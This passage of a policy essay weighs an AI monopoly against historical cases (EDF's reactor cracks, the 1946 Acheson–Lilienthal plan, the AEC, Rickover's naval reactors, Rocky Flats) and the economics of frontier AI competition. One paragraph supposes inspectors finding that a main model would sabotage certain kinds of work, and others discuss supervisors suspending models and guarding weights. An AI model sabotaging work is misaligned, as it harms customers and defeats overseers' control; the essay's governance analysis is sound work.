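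In autumn 2021, during an inspection that French reactors undergo every ten years, EDF found cracks in pipes that carry emergency cooling water to the Civaux 1 reactor. The cause was stress corrosion, in which steel under tension cracks from contact with water. If such a pipe broke, the reactor could lose cooling water and part of the system for replacing it at the same time.

EDF shut the three other reactors of the same design as Civaux 1 to check them. It then found similar cracks in a smaller type of reactor at Penly. By spring 2022 it had 12 reactors out of service for corrosion checks or repairs. These outages and ordinary maintenance, some of it delayed by the pandemic, left 32 of the 56 reactors idle at the end of August.

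EDF's nuclear output fell 23%, from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, the lowest total since 1988. France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time since 1980. EDF had to buy electricity to supply customers it had already promised to serve, while Russia's invasion of Ukraine was pushing prices very high. It lost €17.9 billion that year, though part of the loss came from a government order to sell power cheaply to its competitors.

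EDF found the cracks and shut the reactors itself. The ASN's job was to review EDF's inspection plan and repairs, and it kept pressing EDF after the worst of the crisis. In early 2023 EDF reported a crack 23 millimetres deep in a pipe wall 27 millimetres thick at Penly 1, in a place where it had not expected stress corrosion, and the ASN told it to revise its plan.

The energy shortage did affect other rules. In the summer of 2022, the authorities let five nuclear plants release warmer water into rivers than their permits normally allowed, because France needed the electricity. The limits were environmental rules, not reactor safety standards, but relaxing them shows the pressure a regulator faces when a country can't easily do without the company it regulates.

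### When stopping the firm means stopping everything

The ASN had warned in 2013 that France needed enough spare electricity to cope if a serious fault common to several reactors forced them all to shut down at once.

EDF had built its reactors in a few standard series, which made them cheaper to build and easier to inspect. Once engineers understood the cracks at Civaux, they knew where to look in other reactors. But a shared design also means that one fault can stop many reactors at once. Suppose every design has a 5% chance of a fault that forces its reactors to stop. A fleet with one design has a 5% chance of stopping entirely. A fleet with ten designs of equal capacity and unrelated faults loses the same capacity on average, but has only about a 1% chance of losing three or more designs at once. Having several series partly protected France. The 16 reactors most prone to the cracks belonged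 to two of its newer series, while its 32 oldest reactors were much less affected.

An AI monopoly could have a more severe version of the same weakness. It would probably build most of its products on one or two models, and every copy of a model has the same faults. If inspectors found that the main model would sabotage certain kinds of work, they might have to switch it off for every customer at once. Having competing developers would reduce this risk, but by less than the ten-design example suggests, because developers use similar training methods and may make similar mistakes.

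The supervisor could require the company to keep an older, well-tested model ready for customers to switch to. This would be cheaper than keeping spare power stations, and it would make the supervisor's threat to suspend the newest model more believable. The older model would need to have been trained differently enough, or it might share the newest model's fault.

It would be easier still to act before anyone depended on the new model. TEPCO's unit 7 has been off since 2011, so the NRA can keep it off without causing a blackout, whereas EDF's reactors were already supplying the country when the cracks appeared. An AI supervisor would be in the NRA's position if the company needed permission before each large training run and each release. Customers would keep the models they already had while the inspectors decided. The company would still lose money during the wait, so, as at Chubu, some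 of its staff might be tempted to falsify the evidence. The supervisor would need to give other employees a safe way to report any falsification.

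## Atomic energy after 1946: monopoly as a means of control

After the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, its government looked for a way to stop other countries from building their own. In 1946, five consultants to the State Department proposed giving one international body the sole right to do dangerous atomic work. AT&T and the electric utilities had mostly defended their monopolies as cheaper or more orderly than competition, whereas the consultants wanted a monopoly because they thought it would make a ban on atomic weapons easier to enforce. The United Nations never put their plan into effect, but Congress created a government monopoly over atomic energy at home that same year. The history of that monopoly shows what can go wrong when one organisation both promotes a dangerous technology and judges its safety.

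### Why inspectors would not be enough

The consultants explained their plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Dean Acheson chaired the committee that appointed them. David Lilienthal, their chairman, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity producer, and Chester Barnard ran AT&T's New Jersey subsidiary. J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

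The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 first considered a system of inspection. Under the most obvious treaty, countries would promise not to build bombs but could still run reactors for power, and inspectors would check that they complied. But a reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, so inspectors would have to work out what the owner meant to do with it.

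The consultants cited an estimate that a single national plant for enriching uranium (concentrating the rare form that bombs need) would require 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. Barnard and colleagues doubted that good scientists would take such a dreary job, and thought it might attract the kind of men who had joined the Prohibition squads. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind, and might not recognize a factory that used a principle they had never heard of. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

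### Making the work itself illegal

Barnard and colleagues proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, the mine itself would be the violation, so nobody would have to prove what the uranium was for. They pointed out that it is much easier for inspectors to spot a forbidden operation than to tell whether someone is misusing a lawful one.

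Some made-up numbers show how much this could help. Suppose countries lawfully run 100 plants, and one plant secretly diverts material to bombs. Inspectors catch a guilty plant 90% of the time but wrongly accuse 5% of the innocent ones. On average they will make 0.9 correct accusations and 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 false ones, so only about 15% of their accusations will be right. Few governments would risk a war on evidence like that. If no country may run such a plant, an inspector who finds one has found a violation.

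Someone would still have to find a secret bomb programme, but the consultants thought one would be hard to hide because it needed so many large and unusual facilities, from the mine to the weapons factory. The Authority could also make its own operations easier to check, for instance by not mining a uranium deposit whose output would be hard to measure.

The plan was weaker on who would check the Authority. A UN body, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee it, and its plants would be spread among many countries so that none could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its soil. This would guard against theft by governments but do much less to stop the Authority from running its own plants carelessly.

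### Safe and dangerous work

The monopoly would have covered only dangerous activities. Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the main problems in making a bomb, or could do so after small changes. The Authority alone would therefore have carried out uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives. Universities and companies could still have used radioactive tracers in medicine and, with a licence, run small research reactors.

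Power stations were harder to classify. The consultants hoped that countries could run them on "denatured" fuel, meaning uranium or plutonium mixed with other forms of the same element to make it unsuitable for bombs. The Authority would own this fuel and lease it out. A country that seized the fuel from one power station might need two or three years to make a few bombs, so others would have time to respond. But only the dangerous reactors could produce fuel for the safe ones, and the consultants expected each kind to supply about half of all atomic power.

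The consultants warned that new discoveries would move the line between safe and dangerous, which was one reason they wanted the Authority to research explosives. They were right to worry, since in 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made from lower-grade plutonium, which suggests that denatured plutonium would have been a weak safeguard. The consultants also thought that people might never reproduce the fusion reactions that power the sun, but American scientists did so in a bomb six years later. This second mistake would have done less damage to the plan. A hydrogen bomb needs a uranium or plutonium bomb to set it off, so control of uranium would still have worked.

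### Baruch's version and its failure

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. The consultants had left out penalties because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, but Baruch insisted on them. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for swift and certain punishment and said that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. He wanted a fast response because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

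Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban atomic weapons first and discuss enforcement afterwards, the reverse of Baruch's order. He also refused to give up the veto. The UN's atomic energy commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*), with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it.

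Baruch's penalties probably did not decide the outcome. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but under the Security Council, where he kept his veto. The Americans were not very flexible either, since they intended to keep their bombs until the controls were working. Other countries would have had to open their uranium deposits to the Authority while the United States was still armed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes might have been enough.

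Researchers who compare AI with atomic energy have mostly drawn cautionary lessons from this. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews their work, including the argument of Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. That is a serious problem for any international AGI project, but a smaller one for a monopoly inside a single country, where the legislature doesn't need companies' consent to forbid them to compete. The failure also doesn't show whether exclusivity would have made violations easier to spot, because nobody tried it.

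### One agency with three jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency with five commissioners, and gave it almost complete control of nuclear technology in the United States. Private companies could work for the AEC but could not own nuclear material or build commercial reactors. Congress relaxed the law in 1954, partly because it feared that Britain and the Soviet Union would get ahead in nuclear power. Utilities could now build reactors, though the government still owned the fuel and lent it to them.

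From then on the AEC had to make weapons, encourage the new industry and protect the public from it. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), Walker and Wellock conclude that these duties "proved to be incompatible" within one agency. They were historians at the agency that later took over the AEC's regulatory work, so they had no obvious reason to defend the old arrangement, but they also credit the AEC with careful rules and high standards.

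The conflict showed almost at once. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's advisory committee of outside experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run safely there. The AEC refused to show this report to the governor of Michigan, and would give it to Congress only if Congress kept it confidential. While the application was pending, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. In August the commissioners voted three to one to approve construction, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal in the reactor blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though very little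 radioactivity escaped.

Congress responded to the 1956 dispute by requiring public hearings and making the advisory committee's reports public. Its staff also considered splitting the AEC but advised against it because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. The consultants had made the same point about inspectors ten years earlier.

### The hearings on emergency cooling

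A reactor's fuel stays hot after the reactor shuts down, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to pump in more before the fuel melts. In the first commercial reactors, engineers trusted the containment building to hold the radioactivity even if this system failed. Reactors then quickly grew so large that a melted core might break through the building. By 1967 an AEC task force had accepted that this could happen, and public safety depended much more on emergency cooling that nobody had tested at full scale.

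The AEC was slow to test it. It moved money from safety research on existing reactors to the fast breeder, a new type of reactor that makes more fuel than it uses and that the AEC's leaders badly wanted to develop. Its regulatory staff were also overwhelmed. From 1965 to 1970, their number grew by about 50% while their caseload grew by about 600%.

In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core. Steam pressure held the water back, and about 90% of it ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The result cast doubt on the calculations used to predict that real systems would work. It did not prove that they would fail, because the model was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real core, and differed from a power reactor in other ways. Walker and Wellock report that the AEC tried to keep the tests quiet,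 even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, partly because it was then seeking money for the breeder. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim safety rules, hoping to settle the matter quickly.

Critics objected, and the AEC held 135 days of public hearings between January 1972 and July 1973, producing more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Ford (1974), who took part for the critics, points out that the board hearing the evidence consisted of AEC employees. The outside advisory committee did not participate. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*, a letter to the AEC's chairman, Siess (1972) explained that the committee would give the public only written reports of its consensus, and that neither its members nor its staff should take part in person. Critics therefore could not question the people best placed to say where the experts disagreed.

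Some experts did disagree with the AEC. Committee minutes from around 1970, now held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, show that Morris Rosen, an AEC reactor specialist, doubted that computer models could predict what would happen after a large pipe break. In 1971 he and a colleague, Robert Colmar, advised against relying on such models for licensing, but the AEC went ahead. Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later recalled a congressman telling him that if he was so concerned about reactor safety, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy. He lost his post in 1973, though he had also quarrelled with the AEC about which reactors to develop. Carl Hocevar, who had worked on the computer models in Idaho, resigned in 1974 so that he could criticise the AEC openly. Because the AEC paid for most of the research in the field, an expert who fell out with it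 had few other places to go.

The AEC's reassurances about the danger may have been correct. Its final rules made fairly small changes, such as lowering the highest permitted temperature of the fuel's metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. A federal appeals court later upheld its refusal to shut down or slow twenty reactors, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). When engineers finally simulated a broken pipe in a small working reactor in 1978, the emergency water reached the core and the fuel stayed cooler than predicted. But the AEC had hidden bad news and pressured doubters, which made even its correct reassurances very hard to believe.

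In 1974 Congress divided the AEC in two. One agency took over research and weapons, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety. Critics had long complained that the AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, but the oil crisis also contributed to the split, because President Nixon wanted an agency that would license reactors faster. The NRC is now under similar pressure. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to rewrite its regulations, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners, which no president had done before, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) describes the aim of the overhaul as faster, more efficient and more consistent licensing. Separating the regulator from the promoter removes one conflict of interest, but it does not protect the regulator from a government that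 wants more reactors.

The AEC's record seems to contradict the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which proposed that developers do the inspecting because they would know the most. The two are easier to reconcile if we distinguish inspecting others from inspecting oneself. People who build reactors are good at recognising somebody else's secret reactor and have little reason to excuse it, but they have plenty of reasons to excuse faults in their own. An AI monopoly's engineers could therefore help the government look for illegal training runs, while a separate supervisor with its own researchers judged the monopoly.

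### Rickover's submarines and Rocky Flats

After 1954 the AEC mostly judged power reactors that belonged to others. Its military work is a better test of a true monopoly, because nobody competed to run the country's submarine reactors or to make plutonium parts for its bombs. These two programmes had very different results.

Hyman Rickover led the Navy's reactor programme from the late 1940s until 1982, holding posts in both the Navy and the AEC. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, put to sea in January 1955. American naval reactors have since run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a meltdown or, by the Navy's account, any release of radioactivity that significantly harmed people or the environment. But the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 men aboard, probably after a seawater pipe burst. Investigators thought that the reactor had then shut down, leaving the submarine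 without the propulsion to reach the surface. The Navy later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster.

Rickover preferred proven designs, so when the sodium-cooled reactor on another submarine, the *Seawolf*, had leaks, he replaced it with the water-cooled kind that the *Nautilus* used. He interviewed officers himself before they could join the programme, and trained crews on working reactors on land. His representatives worked inside the shipyards and laboratories and reported directly to him. Examiners regularly tested each crew at sea, and a crew that failed could lose permission to run its reactor. Westinghouse and General Electric ran separate laboratories for him, so he could compare two sets of experts even though he was the only customer. The AEC's safety staff and its outside advisory committee also reviewed his designs but could not veto them.

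The Rocky Flats plant, about 16 miles from Denver, made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989. Dow Chemical ran it for the AEC, and Rockwell International took over in 1975. Plutonium caught fire there in 1957 and 1969, and the second fire was far more expensive. Thousands of drums of contaminated oil leaked into the ground outside, and the wind carried some of the plutonium off the site. The public learned of this contamination only after the 1969 fire, when a group of local scientists took their own soil samples. In June 1989 the FBI raided the plant to investigate environmental crimes. Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten such crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. The cleanup cost about $7 billion.

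Both programmes were secret and government-owned, and neither needed a licence from an outside regulator. So neither monopoly nor independent supervision alone can explain the difference between them.

The difference probably depends largely on who would get hurt. The Navy could lose a submarine and its crew in a reactor accident, and foreign ports could close to its other nuclear submarines. Plutonium in the soil around Rocky Flats did not slow bomb production, and the people at risk were neighbours who did not know about it. Nuclear plant owners who bought pumps to save their reactors but no filters to protect the public had much the same incentives as the bomb producers.

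That can't be the whole explanation, because Soviet submariners also had every reason to want safe reactors. Eight men on the K-19 died of radiation sickness within weeks of a coolant leak in 1961, and an explosion during refuelling killed ten people near Vladivostok in 1985. The Soviet Navy was also a monopoly, but it rushed submarines into service to catch up with the Americans. Rickover had the expertise to judge his contractors' work and the authority to reject it, even when this delayed a ship. At Rocky Flats the government relied much more on what the contractor told it, and paid the company mainly to meet production targets.

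Rickover's methods also relied on one very stubborn man staying in charge for over thirty years. The Navy censured him in 1985 for accepting more than $67,000 in gifts from a submarine builder. When he retired, President Reagan issued an order that preserved the programme's structure and gave its director an eight-year term. The programme's record has held up under his successors, which suggests that others can copy at least some of his methods.

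A supervisor of AI development could copy several of these measures, such as placing inspectors inside the laboratory and having two research teams check each other's results. It would still have to watch most closely for harms like those at Rocky Flats, where the model keeps working but people outside the company suffer.

### Chips, algorithms and copied models

The Acheson–Lilienthal plan depended on controlling uranium. No one could make a bomb without it, rich deposits were rare, and in 1946 it had few commercial uses. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that the analogy with AI is limited because nuclear energy is a well-defined set of techniques that use specific and unevenly distributed materials.

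Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A supervisor could record each chip as it left the factory and require its owner to report any sale. Large data centres are also hard to hide. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, needs 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use. Its power lines and cooling equipment would show up in satellite pictures.

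Owning chips cannot be the violation, however, because too many people need them for lawful work. A data centre that trains a new model looks much like one that uses an old model to answer customers' questions. Even the computing can look similar, since developers now train models partly by having them produce huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones. A supervisor would therefore again have to judge how people use a lawful facility, which the consultants wanted to avoid. To regain the advantage the consultants sought, a government would have to either reserve the largest data centres for the monopoly, which would disrupt far more of the economy than control of uranium did, or inspect what everyone else's data centres were running.

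Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing needed for a model of a given ability, whereas physics sets a minimum quantity of uranium for a bomb that better engineering can reduce only so far. If the computing requirement fell by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 / 3^4, or about 1.2 × 10^24, in four years. The supervisor would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each time more universities and small companies would fall under the ban. Nobody can restrict an algorithm once it is public, so developers close behind the leader would benefit as much as anyone.

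Copied models are the biggest difference. Plants that handle plutonium keep accounts of it, much as a shop counts its stock:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 20, ships 15 and ends with 103, then 2 kilograms are missing. This method is imperfect. Over its lifetime, Rocky Flats had more than a tonne of plutonium unaccounted for, probably because of measurement errors and material stuck in pipes and waste. But stealing nuclear material at least reduces the stock, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the accounts would still balance after the theft. The thief could then run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train.

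An AI monopoly could adopt the consultants' idea of leasing by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting customers use the model remotely, as developers of closed models already do. It could then cut off anyone who misused the model. But the Authority could have asked for its fuel back, whereas a stolen model could spread to many computers before anyone noticed the theft.

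## Frontier AI as a public utility: would a monopoly form by itself or have to be imposed?

A company that wanted to compete with AT&T or an electric utility usually had to put up its own wires first, which gave the established firm some protection even without a legal ban. Whether AI developers have similar protection is less clear. If the costs of frontier AI favour a single firm, a government could wait for one to win and then supervise it. If they don't, the government would have to close or merge existing developers and keep new ones from starting.

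### The test for a natural monopoly

In symbols, a market is a natural monopoly if:

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

C is the total cost of producing a given quantity, and Q1 and Q2 are the quantities that the two firms would produce.

Training a frontier model costs a lot no matter how many people use it, while each answer costs very little. Suppose that training costs $1 billion, an answer costs one cent, and customers want 500 billion answers a year. One firm would spend $1 billion + $5 billion = $6 billion. Two firms with half the customers each would spend 2 × ($1 billion + $2.5 billion) = $7 billion, because both have to train a model. In this example the market is a natural monopoly, because one firm can serve it for less than two can.

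With these costs it would pass at any size, but a single firm never saves more than the $1 billion. If customers wanted ten times as many answers, one firm would spend $51 billion and two would spend $52 billion, a difference of less than 2%. Customers who slightly preferred the second firm's model would probably pay that much extra for it.

Goldstein and Salib therefore compare the cost of training with the size of the market. Their rough figures for OpenAI are $1 billion to train GPT-5, about $5 billion to run its models, and more than $13 billion in revenue for 2025. They conclude that AI is not a natural monopoly, although an industry with those costs strictly passes the formal test. They point out that once a ping-pong ball factory is at capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first firm could. But an AI developer can copy a trained model to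 another data centre without training it again, so the comparison doesn't fit very well. Their stronger argument is that training costs too little, compared with the size of the market, to keep competitors out.

### Why one firm might win

Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in 2022 that machine learning has the cost structure of a natural monopoly. He also expected the first successful product to collect data from its users before anyone else could. The developer would use that data to improve the product, which would attract more users and bring in more data.

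Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, reached a similar conclusion about the models behind products like ChatGPT. They added that skilled staff and computing power were scarce. But they expected a natural monopoly only among the most capable models, with intense competition among slightly less capable ones.

When they wrote, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. Fourteen months later, Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4, and described the competition as fierce. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. The ranking came from people who compared two models' answers without being told which model had written which. It turns the difference D between two models' scores into the chance that people prefer the higher-scoring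 one:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The best model was 37 points ahead of the second, so people would prefer its answer about 55% of the time. They would prefer it to the fourth model's answer about 58% of the time.

Korinek and Vipra still thought that a monopoly could form later, partly because training costs were rising so fast. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI, and half of that is left after paying to run the models. If each firm must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier, there is enough money for five firms. Now suppose the cost of staying at the frontier triples every year, about as fast as spending on computing for frontier models had been growing, while the market doubles every year. Two years later, $200 billion is left to cover costs of $90 billion per firm, which is enough for only two. If the market also tripled every year, it could still support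 five, but nobody knows whether the market or the cost will grow faster.

Internet companies went through a shake-out of this kind. Many lost money for years, and the few that survived then earned monopoly profits. The AI industry showed early signs of the same pattern. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs helped lead to the deal.

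They also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the firm with the best model uses it to build the next one faster than its rivals can. The firm's lead keeps growing unless further progress becomes too difficult too quickly. This is the most plausible way for a monopoly to form without government help, and it could happen quickly.

### Why competition might last

Goldstein and Salib point out that the main analyses predicting a monopoly came before two developments in the industry, one of which was the success of fast followers. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years.

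Followers also benefit because extra computing brings smaller and smaller improvements. Suppose a model's average error in predicting text falls in proportion to computing^(−0.05). A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing would then have an error only 12% higher, since 10^0.05 is about 1.12. (A small difference in average error can still decide whether a model manages a hard task, so the cheaper model may be less useful than this suggests.)

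In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that easily beat GPT-4. Its training cost just over $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. The lower figure excludes the research DeepSeek needed to make training so cheap, but imitators don't have to repeat all of it.

Because followers catch up quickly, nobody can keep a monopoly on today's abilities for long, but eventually only one firm might be able to afford frontier development. There could then be one leader and many followers, much as Vipra and Korinek expected in 2023. A safety supervisor would still have to worry about the followers, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is dangerous even if a better one exists.

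Training has also changed. Developers now improve models largely by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics. Engineers build the environments in which models practise, so data from users matters much less than Narechania expected. This weakens the comparison with social media. However, developers must pay upfront to build these environments, which adds to the fixed costs that favour large firms.

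Goldstein and Salib add that a little market power may be useful. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt showed that firms innovate most when they face some competition but can still profit from an invention. An AI developer with the best model can charge high prices for several months, until followers catch up, and then it has to improve again. Utility regulation would disrupt this by giving the government a say in which improvements to pay for, when leading experts disagree about what will work. For now, Goldstein and Salib would do nothing about market power.

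They deliberately leave out the argument that slower progress would give society more time to deal with catastrophic risks, although they sympathise with it. One of their scenarios shows why that argument matters. In 2045, four AI companies each have $10 trillion in revenue, but competition has cut their profits to 1% of revenue, or $100 billion each. If one company spent an extra 2% of its revenue on safety and the others didn't, it would lose $100 billion a year. A protected monopoly could afford this. So could the four companies if the law required all of them to do it, because they could all raise their prices.

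In 2024, researchers at RAND listed criteria for judging whether a monopoly would form by itself. Coggle's *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, an outline of their report, gives five: whether the products are alike, whether larger firms have lower costs, whether firms save money by making several products together, how much of their investment firms can't recover, and whether a product improves as more people use it. Larger AI firms clearly have lower costs and save by making several products together, since one trained model can serve millions of people in many industries. A developer also can't recover the money spent on a failed training run, though it can reuse the chips. The benefit from having more users currently looks small. Whether the products are alike is harder to judge, because models with nearly equal scores can still suit different people.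 Some customers pay for two models because one writes better code and the other is better at mathematics.

### The market in 2026

The evidence since then mostly favours the view that competition will last. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number offering the best quality available at some price rose from two to eight in about three years, and a developer typically held that position for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

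The lead in ability has also changed often. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score. By its scores, Google overtook OpenAI in November 2025, OpenAI regained the lead in December, Google took it back in February 2026, and OpenAI was ahead again two weeks later. Each gap was smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the two companies may have been tied. The best models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta released between February and April 2026 scored within about four points of one another.

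Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about eight points behind on average, or four months. The gap varies with the skills and tests used to measure it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills in October 2026. Two months earlier, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

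In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an especially large open-weight model. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, reports that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot published those results itself and could choose tests that suited its model.

These comparisons all leave out models that companies keep for their own use, so a feedback loop could begin before outsiders noticed it. But judging by the published record, the market looks nowhere near having only one firm left.

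Chips and data centres are much more concentrated. According to the OECD, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics chips in 2023, and three companies had 74% of the market for cloud computing. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, still consider computing power the most important bottleneck.

### What utility law could do for AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". Sitaraman, who quotes him, explains that lawmakers never had a fixed test for what counts as a utility and instead looked for features that utilities tend to share. Utilities usually provide something other businesses need, and they sell services, which customers can't resell as they could goods. Competition between them also tends to work badly, for instance because one or a few firms can serve everyone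 efficiently.

Frontier AI fits the first description well. It fits the second only when the developer keeps the model on its own computers, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can pass it on. Whether it fits the third depends on the argument about natural monopoly. Sitaraman therefore asks which parts of the industry need regulation and which legal tools suit each part. Chips might need different rules from models.

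Sitaraman and Narechania had earlier proposed combining utility regulation, industrial policy and a public alternative to private AI, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Helps to Chart the Future of AI Governance in Washington*. Goldstein and Salib object that these measures work against each other, since some would manage a monopoly while others would create competitors for it. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, the policy centre Sitaraman directs, has since published more proposals. Its *Governing Artificial Intelligence* lists them, including "AI neutrality" and a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking.

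Separating lines of business would stop an AI monopoly from taking over neighbouring markets such as medical software but would do little for safety by itself. Separating developers from data centres would help more. Google makes its own AI chips and trains models on them, so a supervisor checking how much computing a training run used would have to rely largely on Google's own records. If developers had to rent computing from an independent company, the supervisor could compare the developer's records with that company's.

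Equal access means similar customers get similar service at similar prices. Korinek and Vipra mention that OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, which put their competitors at a disadvantage. But unequal access can be useful for safety. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, sees the gap between closed and open models as time in which defenders can use the best closed models to prepare for attacks. A strict equal-access rule would give attackers those models on the same day as defenders. Utility law forbids only unreasonable discrimination, so the law could allow a developer to favour customers who had passed a security check. Someone would then have to prevent the developer from using these checks to reward its friends.

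Price control has the least to offer, because competition has already been cutting prices quickly. OpenAI charged $10 for its o3 model to read a million tokens (pieces of words) in April 2025, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August. A monopoly would make price control necessary, and that control could bring back the bias towards spending on equipment that economists feared in electric utilities.

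A public option could be more valuable for safety than for prices. The Ash Center at Harvard recommends publicly owned computing, data and models. Government researchers who trained their own models would be better at judging a company's claims and give the supervisor something to compare the company with. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a public laboratory could win a race at the frontier when Meta reportedly offers engineers $100 million, but they support one with a specific goal that private companies are unlikely to pursue. Safety research could be such a goal.

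Some parts of utility law would hinder a safety supervisor. Utilities are expected to provide continuous service, and regulators judge them partly by how rarely it fails, whereas an AI supervisor might need to switch a model off. The most useful part is probably the power to set quality standards, which Vipra and Korinek take to include safety, combined with a rule that a firm needs permission before it builds. Telephone companies needed such permission from the FCC for new interstate lines. A government could require the same permission from five AI developers as from one, so it wouldn't need a monopoly to use this power.

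### What it would cost to keep everyone else out

A monopoly on frontier AI probably won't form by itself soon, so the state would have to impose one and decide exactly what others may not do. Epoch AI's estimates show how difficult that decision would be. GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, below the 10^26 threshold in California's vetoed bill. Less than six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored only two points lower and took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth as many. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 but scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.5. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but if they are roughly right, a monopoly on training runs above 10^26 operations would have outlawed Grok 4 and left anyone free to build the other two. The threshold would have had to be about 17 times lower to cover Kimi K2.5.

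The number of possible violators would also grow as training became cheaper. If costs keep halving every eight months, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $31 million in 40 months, which many thousands of companies could afford. A high monopoly price would make breaking the law even more tempting.

Inspecting one developer would take fewer people than inspecting several. If each developer needed 50 full-time inspectors, replacing five developers with a monopoly would free 200 inspectors, but the government would then need many of them to look for illegal training in other companies' data centres. Some of this searching would be necessary under common rules too, but a new company could comply with those rules, so it would have a reason to register and let inspectors in. Under an exclusive franchise, it could only give up, hide or move abroad. The American consultants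 of 1946 thought exclusivity would make violations easy to recognise, but they were counting on control of uranium. A ban on other AI developers would lead violators to hide.

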